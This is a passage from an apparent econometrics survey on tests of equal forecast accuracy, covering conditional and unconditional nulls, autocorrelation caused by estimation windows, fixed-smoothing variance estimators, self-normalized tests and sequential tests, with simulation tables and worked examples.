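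They compared the two tests on US data, using a constant-mean forecast and an autoregression with four lags, both estimated on ten-year rolling windows. The data run from 1947 to 2022. The statistics have a 5% critical value of ±1.96:

| Series and test function | Test on ΔL | Test on ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly inflation, lagged ξ | 1.45 | 4.56 |
| Quarterly GDP growth, lagged ξ | 0.24 | 2.27 |
| Monthly inflation, lagged gap between forecasts | −1.09 | 6.18 |
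| Quarterly GDP growth, lagged gap between forecasts | −1.30 | 1.22 |

The test on ξ rejects in three of the four cases, and the test on the loss difference, ΔL, rejects in none. Zhu and Timmermann also give a theoretical example in which the outcome is ρ times its previous value plus a shock, the forecast f is the latest outcome and the forecast g is zero. The null is true only when ρ is ½. If the test function is the average forecast and the shocks are symmetric, the test on ξ can detect small departures from ½, but the test on ΔL has no power against them.

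The advantage comes from the test function, as Zhu and Timmermann acknowledge. The two quantities are closely related:

$$\Delta L_{t+1}=2(g_t-f_t)\,\xi_{t+1}.$$

Because the gap between the forecasts is known at date t, testing ξ with a function $h_t$ is the same as running the Giacomini–White test with $h_t/(g_t-f_t)$. In the theoretical example, a Giacomini–White test with only a constant gives the same statistic as the test on ξ, apart from its sign. The new test is best understood as a useful way to choose a test function.

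It can also detect violations that matter little for choosing a forecast, because dividing by the gap gives more weight to dates when the two forecasts nearly agree and the choice between them has little effect on the loss.

### Does the null have to be true?

One defense of the conditional test is that hardly any exact hypothesis is true. The unconditional null has the same weakness. In the example with independent outcomes, the forecasts tie on average only if the squared mean equals σ²/m exactly, and there is no reason to expect that in an economy either. A null that is nearly true can still be a useful benchmark.

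It is often nearly true at any single date. In that example, if the two forecasts tie on average and the outcomes are normal, the predictable part of the loss difference makes up a fraction 1/(4m + 1) of its variance. That is about 1% for a window of m = 25 and 0.2% for m = 120, so a forecaster would lose little by ignoring the predictable part.

But this defense changes what the test result means. With a suitable test function and a long enough record, the test would reject for almost any two estimated forecasts. A rejection is then weak evidence that the difference is worth acting on, so the researcher has to look at the size of the predicted loss differences.

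A better defense is to test a weaker hypothesis. For a chosen test function, the statistic examines only whether

$$E[h_t\,\Delta L_{t+1}]=0 .$$

If the test function contains a constant and a recession indicator, the condition is that the two forecasts have equal average losses in recessions and equal average losses in expansions. The midpoint does not have to be right at every date. The independent-outcomes example satisfies the condition if recessions are unrelated to the outcomes, even though the full conditional null is false. McCracken's three banks could all satisfy it with three different forecasts.

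Giacomini and White recognized in 2003 that the average product can be zero even when the full null is false, and they treated this as a possible lack of power. If the null is instead the weaker hypothesis, it is true in such cases.

But the weaker hypothesis allows the products $h_t\Delta L_{t+1}$ to be autocorrelated, so it does not justify the simple covariance matrix. In the example, the small predictable differences can last as long as the same observations stay in the window. Conditioning on a smaller information set solves this only if that set includes the past products and the loss difference cannot be predicted from them either.

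The researcher therefore needs a HAC estimator even for one-step forecasts, and the average must be stable over time, as in the Diebold–Mariano test. Zhu and Timmermann note that Giacomini and White allow a HAC estimator when loss differences are positively autocorrelated. Using one gives up much of the simplicity that made the conditional test attractive.

If those conditions hold, a confidence interval is more informative than the test alone. Suppose g's estimated advantage in recessions is 0.3. If the HAC standard error is 0.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, and a forecaster has reason to use g in the next recession. If the standard error is 0.3, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, and the forecaster can't tell from the record which forecast to use.

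## How the estimation window itself creates autocorrelation: findings of 2019–2020

The conditional null rules out autocorrelation in one-step loss differences, but the unconditional null allows it. Rolling windows usually produce it under the unconditional null, because successive forecasts rely on mostly the same data.

### Shared data in a rolling window

Take the earlier comparison of a zero forecast, f, with the average of the latest m outcomes, g, when outcomes vary independently around μ with variance σ². Zhu and Timmermann and McCracken both studied this pair, with μ² = σ²/m so that the two forecasts tie on average. Let $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ be the next shock and $\bar\varepsilon_t$ the average of the latest m shocks, which is the estimation error in g. The loss difference is then

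$$\Delta L_{t+1}=2\bar Y_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}+\left(\mu^2-\bar\varepsilon_t^{\,2}\right).$$

The shock is unpredictable at date t, but the part in parentheses is already known then and changes slowly because the estimation windows overlap. With a window of m = 25 months, this month's average and next month's share 24 of their 25 outcomes, and averages 24 months apart still share one. One-step loss differences can therefore be correlated up to lag m − 1.

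Each shock also affects the comparison more than once. Suppose the rolling average is above μ and another high outcome arrives. That outcome favors g over zero at first, but it then enters the window and pulls the average further from μ, so g does worse in the following months.

With normally distributed shocks, this reversal outweighs the persistence of the estimation error, and the autocorrelations are negative. For m = 25, none is larger than about 0.01 in absolute value, so a researcher would hardly notice them in a plot. But together the 24 autocorrelations reduce the long-run variance to 0.68 times the ordinary variance. A nominal 5% test that ignores them rejects only about 1.7% of the time in large samples.

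### The limiting variance without a correction

Zhu and Timmermann worked out what happens in general to the one-step statistic that uses only a constant and no autocovariances. Under the unconditional null it is still normal in large samples, but its variance is not 1. For shocks with variance 1, skewness κ₁ and expected fourth power κ₂, they give the variance as

$$V_m=\frac{4-\dfrac{4\kappa_1}{\sqrt m}+\dfrac{\kappa_2+3}{m}}{8+\dfrac{\kappa_2-1}{m^2}},$$

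which approaches ½ as the window grows. Zhu and Timmermann's 2022 revision repeats the formula, but the proof contains a slip. It takes the expected fourth power of a sum of k shocks to be k(k − 1) + kκ₂, when the first term should be 3k(k − 1). Correcting this gives

$$V_m=\frac{\dfrac{16}{3}-\dfrac{4\kappa_1}{\sqrt m}+\dfrac{\kappa_2+1}{m}+\dfrac{2}{3m^2}}{8+\dfrac{2}{m}+\dfrac{\kappa_2-3}{m^2}},$$

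which approaches ⅔. Their own simulations fit the corrected version. In a case with a window of 30 and moderately skewed shocks, the printed formula implies a rejection rate of 2.0% and the corrected one 3.5%. The simulated rate was 3.5%.

The slip does not change their two main conclusions. With a long window, the uncorrected test rejects too rarely, with the rate falling to about 1.6%. It can also reject far too often when shocks are strongly skewed.

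Skewness matters because a large shock affects the loss difference both when it arrives and while it remains in the estimation window. Suppose μ is positive and the rare large shocks are all negative. When one arrives, the zero forecast f is closer to the outcome than g is. The outcome then stays in the window for m periods and keeps g inaccurate. Both effects favor f, so the loss differences are positively correlated, and the correlation now reaches lag m. If the rare shocks are positive instead, g gains when the shock arrives and loses afterwards, so the effects partly cancel.

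### When Newey–West is not enough

Zhu and Timmermann simulated 10,000 samples for each combination of skewness, window and record length. They drew shocks from a lognormal distribution turned upside down, so that the extreme values were negative. They compared the uncorrected test with a Newey–West version and with a block t-test, which here treats the average loss differences from the two halves of the record as two observations. The null was true throughout, and the nominal size was 5%:

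| Skewness of shocks | Window m | Forecasts n | No correction | Newey–West | Block t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 3 | 20,000 | 9.6% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| −1.75 | 30 | 20,000 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| −6.2 | 10 | 200 | 17.1% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| −6.2 | 10 | 20,000 | 20.5% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| −33.5 | 10 | 200 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| −33.5 | 10 | 20,000 | 56.2% | 22.2% | 6.1% |

Newey–West works well when skewness is moderate and the record is long. In the last row, however, the test rejects a true null more than four times as often as intended, even with 20,000 forecasts.

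The test rejects too often mainly because the largest shocks are rare. A typical sample contains too few of them, so the average loss difference is too favorable to g and the estimated standard error is too small. The bandwidth, set by a textbook rule, is about 20 at that sample size, which covers all ten correlated lags. The declining weights would by themselves raise the rejection rate only to about 7%.

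A skewness of −33.5 is extreme. An exponential distribution, which is already very lopsided, has a skewness of 2. But financial losses can also be strongly skewed. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) reports that the Diebold–Mariano test tends to over-reject even with 5,000 or more forecasts when the loss differences are heavy-tailed and skewed. Its application compares a rolling-window forecast of value at risk (a threshold that a portfolio's losses should rarely exceed) with a forecast from a model of changing volatility. Most of the extreme loss differences came from dates when the rolling-window forecast did much worse.

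### Bandwidths for rolling windows

Even with well-behaved shocks, the window makes the bandwidth hard to choose. McCracken's 2019 simulations used normal shocks and Newey–West weights, and two of the three bandwidths he tried show the difficulty. Using τ − 1 lags gave fairly accurate sizes in small samples but poor ones in large samples, because it left out too many autocovariances. Using m − 1 lags gave the opposite pattern, because a short record cannot provide good estimates of so many autocovariances. If the window is longer than the evaluation record, some of those autocovariances cannot be estimated at all.

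McCracken also used the sample-based rule from his conditional tests here, because it did at least as well overall. With a one-step horizon, the test rejected a true null 7% to 9% of the time with 25 forecasts and 3% of the time with 1,000. At 12 steps, the rates were 18% to 20% with 25 forecasts and 5% to 7% with 1,000.

The 3% rate arises because the rule captures little of the window's effect. For 1,000 forecasts, the rule gives M = 7. In the example with m = 25, the autocovariances lower the long-run variance by 32%, but Newey–West weights with M = 7 capture only about 6 percentage points of that reduction. Even with M = 25, they capture only about 20 points, because they shrink the later autocovariances.

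Shin and Schor reran the rolling-window design with several variance estimators. These are their one-step rejection rates with normal critical values, averaged over windows of 25, 75, 125 and 175:

| Variance estimate | 75 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No autocovariances | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Newey–West, M = 4 for 75 forecasts and 7 for 1,000 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Newey–West, M = 12 for 75 forecasts and 42 for 1,000 | 9.9% | 5.1% |

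The large bandwidth is appropriate for the long record but not for the short one. With 75 forecasts, omitting the autocovariances gives the test almost exactly its intended size, but only because the resulting error is still small relative to other errors.

The under-rejection also reduces power. In one of McCracken's experiments, the two forecasts would be equally accurate with an estimation window of 125 observations, but the forecaster used 175, so the null was slightly false. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, the nominal 5% test rejected only 2% of the time. The test detected a larger violation more often. When the forecasts would be equally accurate with a window of 25 and the forecaster used 175, it rejected 79% of the time with 1,000 forecasts, but only 15% of the time with 175 forecasts.

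### Expanding windows

An expanding window makes the overlap permanent, because each forecast uses all the data used in earlier forecasts. Zhu and Timmermann illustrate this with independent outcomes that have mean zero and variance 1. Forecast g is the average of all t outcomes so far, and forecast f is $1/\sqrt t$. The estimation error in g has variance 1/t and the squared bias of f is also 1/t, so the two forecasts have the same expected squared error at every date.

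The uncorrected statistic is not normal even in large samples. Its distribution depends on how much of the sample the researcher sets aside before making the first forecast:

| Share of the sample before the first forecast | Correct 5% critical value | Actual size using 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.99 | 25% |
| 25% | 3.25 | 20% |
| 50% | 2.70 | 16% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 7% |

A conventional HAC estimator would not fix this, because the dependence extends across the whole record while the bandwidth covers a shrinking fraction of it as $n$ grows. The forecast $1/\sqrt t$ is artificial, chosen to keep the tie exact, but forecasts from any expanding window would also share data.

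### One estimate used forever

With a fixed window, all the forecasts share the same estimation data. In the example, g is the average of the first m outcomes and never changes. Write δ for the error in that one estimate, so that g = μ + δ. The loss difference becomes

$$\Delta L_{t+1}=2(\mu+\delta)\,\varepsilon_{t+1}+\left(\mu^2-\delta^2\right).$$

Before the first m outcomes arrive, the expected value of δ² is σ²/m, which equals μ². The expected loss difference is zero at every later date, so the unconditional null is true.

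But the researcher gets only one draw of δ. As the record grows, the shocks average out and the mean loss difference converges to μ² − δ². This limit is random, and it is zero only if δ equals μ or −μ, which has probability zero for normal shocks. The standard error shrinks toward zero, so the t-statistic grows without limit.

With μ = 0.2, σ = 1 and m = 25, the t-statistic is centered on these values:

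| Average of the first 25 outcomes | Mean loss difference settles at | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.03 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 15 |
| 0.2 | +0.04 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −5 |

The record eventually produces a decisive rejection in every row, but the winner depends on the luck of the first 25 months.

Dividing the mean loss difference by its standard error also shows how fast the problem grows. With normal shocks, the absolute value of the statistic behaves like that of

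$$Z+\tfrac12\sqrt{n/m}\,(1-W),$$

where Z and W are independent standard normal variables and W is δ divided by its standard deviation. Only the ratio of n to m matters. A nominal 5% test should reject about 11% of the time when n = m and about 70% of the time when n is 40 times m.

McCracken's simulations agree. Here are his one-step rejection rates under a true null, for both kinds of window:

| Window m | Fixed, n = 25 | Fixed, n = 175 | Fixed, n = 1,000 | Rolling, n = 25 | Rolling, n = 175 | Rolling, n = 1,000 |
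|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 39% | 70% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 75 | 11% | 19% | 51% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 125 | 10% | 14% | 40% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 175 | 9% | 12% | 34% | 9% | 6% | 3% |

A longer fixed window delays the problem but does not remove it.

### Why stable variances and autocovariances do not help

In *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, a two-page note in *Econometrica*, McCracken (2020) used a counterexample of this kind to challenge two published claims. Giacomini and White had claimed that their unconditional test is asymptotically normal with a fixed window, and Diebold (2015) had claimed that the Diebold–Mariano statistic is asymptotically normal whenever the loss differences are covariance stationary.

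The loss differences in the example are covariance stationary. Their mean is always zero, and for m = 25 their variance is always about 0.323. Their autocovariance is 0.0032 at every lag, because δ² enters every loss difference. This is a correlation of only 0.01, but because it doesn't decline with the lag, the autocovariances have an infinite sum and the long-run variance does not exist. In repeated samples, the variance of the mean loss difference falls toward 0.0032 as n grows, whereas the test requires it to fall to zero.

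No choice of bandwidth can solve this problem. δ is constant within a single record, so a HAC estimator that uses deviations from the sample mean subtracts it out, and the remaining deviations look like uncorrelated noise. To see the variation in δ, a researcher would need many records, each with its own first m observations.

Giacomini and White's proof infers that the loss differences are mixing because each depends on a bounded stretch of data. This leaves a gap for the fixed window, where the m + 1 observations behind each loss difference are the first m and the latest one, so the stretch they span grows with each new forecast. McCracken suspects that Giacomini and White misread the condition in the mathematical result they relied on, though he calls this speculation.

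The conditional null avoids the problem because it rules out a predictable gap such as μ² − δ². When McCracken simulated the artificial fixed-window process that satisfies this null, the one-step test with only a constant rejected it 5% to 7% of the time at every sample size.

McCracken calls it "ill-advised" to test the null of equal unconditional finite-sample accuracy using the Diebold–Mariano statistic with a fixed window. A researcher testing that null can instead re-estimate the models on a rolling window and use a HAC estimator, but the bandwidth problems above then apply.

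The advice does not apply to a forecaster who has already estimated the coefficients and plans never to update them. That forecaster wants to know whether these particular coefficients beat the alternative, not whether the method would win on average over all possible first windows. Given δ, the loss differences in the example are independent, and their mean, μ² − δ², is the quantity of interest. The same t-statistic is then valid, and a large value in a long record is a correct rejection.

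## Covariance methods for short evaluation samples, 2005–2026

A HAC estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true long-run variance as the number of forecasts grows. But with only 40 or 100 forecasts, the estimate can be far from the true variance. The Diebold–Mariano test still compares its statistic with 1.96, as though the estimate were exact.

### Why normal critical values fail

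Suppose an estimate of the long-run variance Ω is the average of the squares of B independent normal variables with mean zero and variance Ω. The estimate is unbiased but skewed. With B = 4, it falls below the true value 59% of the time and below half the true value 26% of the time. An estimate that is too small inflates the test statistic and causes false rejections.

If the estimate is also independent of the mean loss difference, the statistic has Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom, which produces large values more often than the normal distribution does. The table shows the effect at record lengths of 40, 100 and 1,000, using a common rule for B. The last column gives the power of the t-test when a test using the true Ω would have 80% power.

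| Forecasts | B | Correct 5% critical value | Actual size using 1.96 | Power using the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 2.78 | 12% | 56% |
| 100 | 8 | 2.31 | 9% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 2.02 | 6% | 78% |

The correct critical value removes the false rejections, but the test then misses more real differences.

Newey–West estimates are also too small on average in short samples. With 40 uncorrelated loss differences and a bandwidth of M = 9, the expected estimate is about 21% below the true variance.

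### Fixed-smoothing inference

In conventional theory, the bandwidth M grows more slowly than the sample size n, so M/n approaches zero and the noise in the variance estimate disappears in the limit. In 2005, Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang instead kept the ratio b = M/n fixed as n grows, so the noise remains in the limit and the critical values account for it. The limiting distribution depends on b but not on Ω, which cancels when the mean is divided by its standard error. This approach, called fixed-b, belongs to a wider family called fixed-smoothing inference.

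For Newey–West weights, Shin and Schor give Kiefer and Vogelsang's approximation to the 5% critical value:

$$c(b)=1.9600+2.9694b+0.4160b^2-0.5324b^3 .$$

When b is close to zero, the critical value is the usual 1.96. In 2018, Eben Lazarus and colleagues recommended setting M to 1.3√n, rounded up. They chose this rule to balance errors in size against losses of power, rather than to minimize the mean squared error of the variance estimate.

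They also recommended a cosine estimator, which has the form assumed in the first table. Number the loss differences from 1 to n and compute

$$\hat\lambda_j=\sqrt{\frac2n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta L_t\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi j(t-\frac12)}{n}\right],\qquad
\hat\Omega_{\cos}=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\hat\lambda_j^2 .$$

Each cosine wave sums to zero over the sample, so the average loss difference drops out. Wave j completes j half-cycles, and the slowest waves pick up slow movements in relative accuracy. The critical value comes from the t distribution with B degrees of freedom, where B is the number of waves. The recommended B is 0.4n^{2/3}, rounded down, where n is the number of loss differences.

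The four invented quarters from the start show why the choice of B matters. Their squared-error loss differences are −4, −4, +5 and +3, and the three possible waves give squares of 49.1, 1.0 and 15.9. The average is 22, the ordinary sample variance. In general, using all n − 1 waves reproduces the textbook t-test, which ignores autocorrelation. Using only the slowest waves allows for autocorrelation but gives a noisier estimate because it averages fewer squares.

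Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotic*, applied this approach to the Diebold–Mariano test. One of their estimators uses the periodogram, which measures how strongly a series moves at each frequency. Its waves complete whole cycles:

$$\hat\Omega_{\text{per}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac1n\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Delta L_t\,e^{-i2\pi jt/n}\right|^2 .$$

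Here i is the square root of −1, and m is the number of frequencies, not the estimation window. Each frequency contributes a squared cosine sum and a squared sine sum, so the test uses the t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. m is usually the cube root of n, rounded down. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, found that fixed-smoothing tests also have the correct size for density forecasts, which give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes.

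Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed a simpler method in 2010. The researcher divides the record into q consecutive blocks, averages the loss differences in each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the q averages:

$$t_q=\frac{\bar D}{\sqrt{s^2/q}},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{j=1}^{q}(D_j-\bar D)^2 .$$

Here $D_j$ is the average in block j and $\bar D$ is the mean of those averages. The critical value comes from the t distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom. The method works if the blocks are long enough for their averages to be nearly independent and normal. With two blocks the critical value is 12.71, so the test rejects only if both averages have the same sign and the smaller is within about 15% of the larger.

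### Forty nowcasts of output growth

In an example from Shin and Schor's software paper, the result depends on the choice of method. The example compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters' nowcasts (forecasts for the current quarter) of US real output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The loss difference is the squared error of the no-change forecast minus that of the survey, so a positive statistic favors the survey.

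For the fixed-b test, 1.3√40 is 8.2, which rounds up to M = 9. The ratio b is 9/40 = 0.225, and the critical value is

$$1.9600+0.6681+0.0211-0.0061=2.64 .$$

For the cosine test, 0.4 × 40^{2/3} is 4.7, which rounds down to B = 4. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a 5% critical value of 2.78. These are the results for all seven tests:

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy? |
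|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano, no autocovariances | 2.79 | 1.96 | yes |
| The same with the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | yes |
| Newey–West, M = 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | yes |
| Newey–West, M = 9, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | no |
| Cosine, B = 4 | 1.83 | 2.78 | no |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | 1.98 | 2.45 | no |
| Five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | no |

The two Newey–West statistics are almost the same, so the conclusions differ because of the critical values. Even with M = 4, the statistic of 2.24 would fall just short of the fixed-b critical value of 2.26. Shin and Schor find that the fixed-b test rejects only for bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3. Their software plots the result at every bandwidth next to the estimated size error and power loss, so users can see whether a conclusion depends on the bandwidth.

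Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing tests when the two groups disagree. That is sensible for controlling false rejections, but the four non-rejections do not show that the no-change forecast is as good as the survey. The block and periodogram tests both have p-values just under 10%. Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the periodogram statistic is 5.21, which is strong evidence for the survey. The non-rejections are most likely due to the small sample of 40 quarters.

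The choice of variance estimate can also make a large difference. For forecasts four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, the statistic is 3.35 with the equal-weight estimate but 2.01 with Newey–West and M = 6, because the equal-weight variance estimate is 36% of the Newey–West estimate. The fixed-b critical value is 2.41, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level with Newey–West.

### Size and power in simulations

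Shin and Schor's simulations include the fixed-smoothing tests. In the design below, the null hypothesis is that a rolling average and a forecast of zero are equally accurate on average. The first three columns of results show how often each nominal 5% test rejects this null hypothesis when it is true, with 75 forecasts. The last two show size-corrected power for one-step forecasts when it is false. To calculate this power, they replaced each test's critical value with the one that gave exactly 5% false rejections in their simulations.

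| Test | Size, 1 step | Size, 3 steps | Size, 12 steps | Power, 75 forecasts | Power, 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, normal | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 75.1% |
| Newey–West, small M, normal | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 76.6% |
| Newey–West, large M, normal | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 80.6% |
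| Newey–West, large M, fixed-b | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 80.6% |
| Cosine | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 12.1% | 81.2% |
| Two blocks | 5.1% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 19.4% |
| Five blocks | 5.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 12.4% | 56.8% |
| Ten blocks | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 70.9% |

The two rows for a large M use the same statistic, so the critical values alone reduce the one-step size from 9.9% to 4.4%. The power columns show that the fixed-b and cosine statistics distinguish the two forecasts at least as well as the conventional ones. They do not show the power lost by estimating the variance, because all the tests compared estimate it. With 75 forecasts, every test detects this difference less than 13% of the time.

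Fixed-smoothing tests are not always the most accurate. In a second design, McCracken's artificial process satisfies the conditional null, so one-step loss differences have no autocorrelation. With 1,000 one-step forecasts, the equal-weight test rejects 4.9% of the time, the cosine test 6.4%, the fixed-b test 6.8% and the five-block test 9.6%.

In 2017, Harvey and colleagues used simulations to show how often equal weights give a negative variance. They also compared remedies in records of 8 to 64 forecasts, using a nominal size of 10%. Treating a negative variance as an automatic rejection raised the actual size to almost 50% in the worst cases, and so did using Newey–West weights with ordinary t critical values. The periodogram test usually stayed close to 10%. Using the periodogram statistic with ordinary t critical values removed only about half of the worst Newey–West distortion, so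 both the new variance estimate and the new critical values were necessary.

The periodogram test loses power when there is no autocorrelation to correct for. For one-step forecasts in the smallest samples, its power was about 15 percentage points below that of the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test, and a version with fewer frequencies lost up to 35 points. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold test for one-step forecasts and the periodogram test for longer horizons.

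### A self-normalized conditional test

The methods described so far test the average loss difference, but the multi-step conditional test requires the long-run covariance matrix of the products $Z=h_t\Delta L_{t+\tau}$. Chen and Lai replace that matrix with a measure of how far the running total of the products deviates from a straight line.

Number the products from 1 to n and define the centered cumulative sums

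$$C_k=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Z_i-\bar Z),\qquad k=0,1,\ldots,n .$$

The sums start and end at zero. If the test function has only one variable, Chen and Lai divide by the squared range of these sums:

$$Q_1=\frac{n\bar Z^2}{R^2},\qquad R=\max_k C_k-\min_k C_k .$$

For example, if the products are 4, 2, −1 and 3, their mean is 2, and the centered cumulative sums, divided by √4, are 0, 1, 1, −0.5 and 0. The range is 1.5, so Q₁ is 4(4)/2.25 = 7.1. Doubling every product would quadruple both the numerator and the denominator, so Q₁ would not change.

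When there are q variables in the test function, $C_k$ is a vector and Chen and Lai use a matrix instead of the range:

$$U=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}C_kC_k',\qquad Q_q=n\bar Z'U^{-1}\bar Z .$$

The unknown covariance cancels here too. In large samples, autocorrelated products have the same cumulative behavior as uncorrelated, unit-variance variables multiplied by a fixed matrix A, where AA′ is the long-run covariance matrix. If $\bar z$ and V are the mean and normalizer of those standard variables, then $\bar Z=A\bar z$ and $U=AVA'$, so

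$$\bar Z'U^{-1}\bar Z=\bar z'A'(AVA')^{-1}A\bar z=\bar z'V^{-1}\bar z .$$

The matrix A no longer appears, so the same critical values apply whatever the autocorrelation. At the 5% level, the values Chen and Lai simulated are 3.07 for Q₁, 103.1 for two variables, 177.0 for three and 258.4 for four. The values for several variables are so large partly because the mean of U is only about a sixth of the long-run covariance matrix. Dividing by six to allow for this reduces 103.1 to 17.2, compared with 5.99 for the chi-squared test.

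U is exactly half the Newey–West matrix with M = n and centered products, so the test for several variables is a fixed-b test with b = 1. Chen and Lai present the absence of a bandwidth as the main advantage, but the researcher has no bandwidth to choose only because the test always uses the largest one, which gives a very noisy estimate.

Their simulations use two- and three-step forecasts and samples of 50 to 400 forecasts. With a constant and a predictor in the test function, the nominal 5% self-normalized test rejected a true null between 4.4% and 6.3% of the time in every case in their main design. With the most persistent predictor and two-step forecasts, it rejected a true null 5.8% of the time with 50 forecasts and 5.0% with 400, compared with the 16% and 12% reported earlier for the HAC test.

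The range-based test with only the predictor did worse, over-rejecting in every case with rejection rates from 6.0% to 10.5%. One probable reason is that the critical values assume a continuous path, while the actual sums take only n steps and can miss the path's extremes. This makes the range too small and the statistic too large, especially in short samples.

To measure power, Chen and Lai set the expected loss difference to 0.2 times the predictor, with an average of zero. The self-normalized tests detected this pattern more often as the sample grew, but tests of average accuracy missed it. The HAC test sometimes rejected more often than the self-normalized test, which Chen and Lai attribute partly to the HAC test's excessive size. They did not correct its power for size, so their comparison does not show how much power a researcher gives up by using the self-normalized test.

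With two variables in the test function, if a test using the true covariance matrix would detect a pattern 80% of the time, the self-normalized test would detect it about 56% of the time. This is a rough estimate based on the limiting distribution. A longer record makes any given pattern easier to detect, but it does not make the normalizer less noisy relative to the matrix it replaces.

A cosine estimator can do better in longer records. Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, use one for conditional tests on groups of series, such as inflation in several countries. For a single series, their statistic reduces to

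$$W=\frac{B-q+1}{qB}\;n\bar Z'\hat\Omega_{\cos}^{-1}\bar Z,$$

where $\hat\Omega_{\cos}$ now comes from the centered products. The critical value comes from the F distribution with q and B − q + 1 degrees of freedom. If B follows the rule of Lazarus and colleagues, the comparable power for two variables is about 37% with 40 forecasts, 60% with 100 and 73% with 400. The self-normalized test is thus more powerful with 40 forecasts, and the cosine test is more powerful from about 100 onwards. This calculation assumes that the slow waves capture all the autocorrelation, which is less likely when the predictor is very persistent.

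The only rival conditional test in Chen and Lai's simulations was the HAC test with default settings and chi-squared critical values. Their results are good evidence against that common practice, but not against fixed-smoothing methods with a moderate bandwidth.

### Sequential tests

All these methods assume that the researcher fixed the length of the record in advance. Someone who tests every quarter and stops at the first significant result will reject too often. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) reports simulations in which a nominal 5% t-test rejected 12% of the time when the user could stop after 150, 300 or 450 of 600 forecasts.

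Their alternative treats the comparison as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose f and g are probabilities of rain. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each outcome by

$$1+\lambda\frac{\Delta L}{d},$$

where d is how much worse g does if the outcome favors f. The bettor chooses λ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the outcome. With f = 0.5, g = 0.8, squared-error loss and λ = 0.5, rain multiplies the capital by 1.27 and a dry day halves it. If the true probability of rain is 0.65, midway between the forecasts, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If it is lower, the bettor should expect to lose. When the null is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the user can reject at that point and stop.

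Henzi and Ziegel's null is that f is at least as good as g at every date, given what the forecaster knew:

$$E[\Delta L_{t+\tau}\mid\mathcal F_t]\le0\quad\text{for every }t .$$

One null hypothesis is that the conditional expectation of forecaster g's advantage over forecaster f is not positive on any date. Unlike the Giacomini–White null, it allows f to be strictly better. Rejecting it means that g was better on some occasion, which suits comparing a new method with an established benchmark. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that g might be slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. They therefore test a weaker null, that the average of these conditional expectations up to any date is never positive. Rejecting that null means that g was better on average from the start of the record up to some date. Their main method also gives a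 confidence interval for the average difference that remains valid however often the user checks it. Applied to 25,165 baseball games, it showed that betting odds outperformed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts on average.

Sequential tests do not require stationarity or an estimate of the long-run variance, but they have less power than a test with a fixed record length. Henzi and Ziegel's method is for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, and Choe and Ramdas's main results require bounded losses, which rules out squared error for an unbounded outcome such as inflation. Sequential tests lose more power at longer horizons. For τ-step forecasts, Henzi and Ziegel divide the record into τ interleaved series of non-overlapping forecasts, bet on each separately, and average the capital. In their simulations, the power gap between this test and Diebold–Mariano was wider at two and three steps than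 at one.
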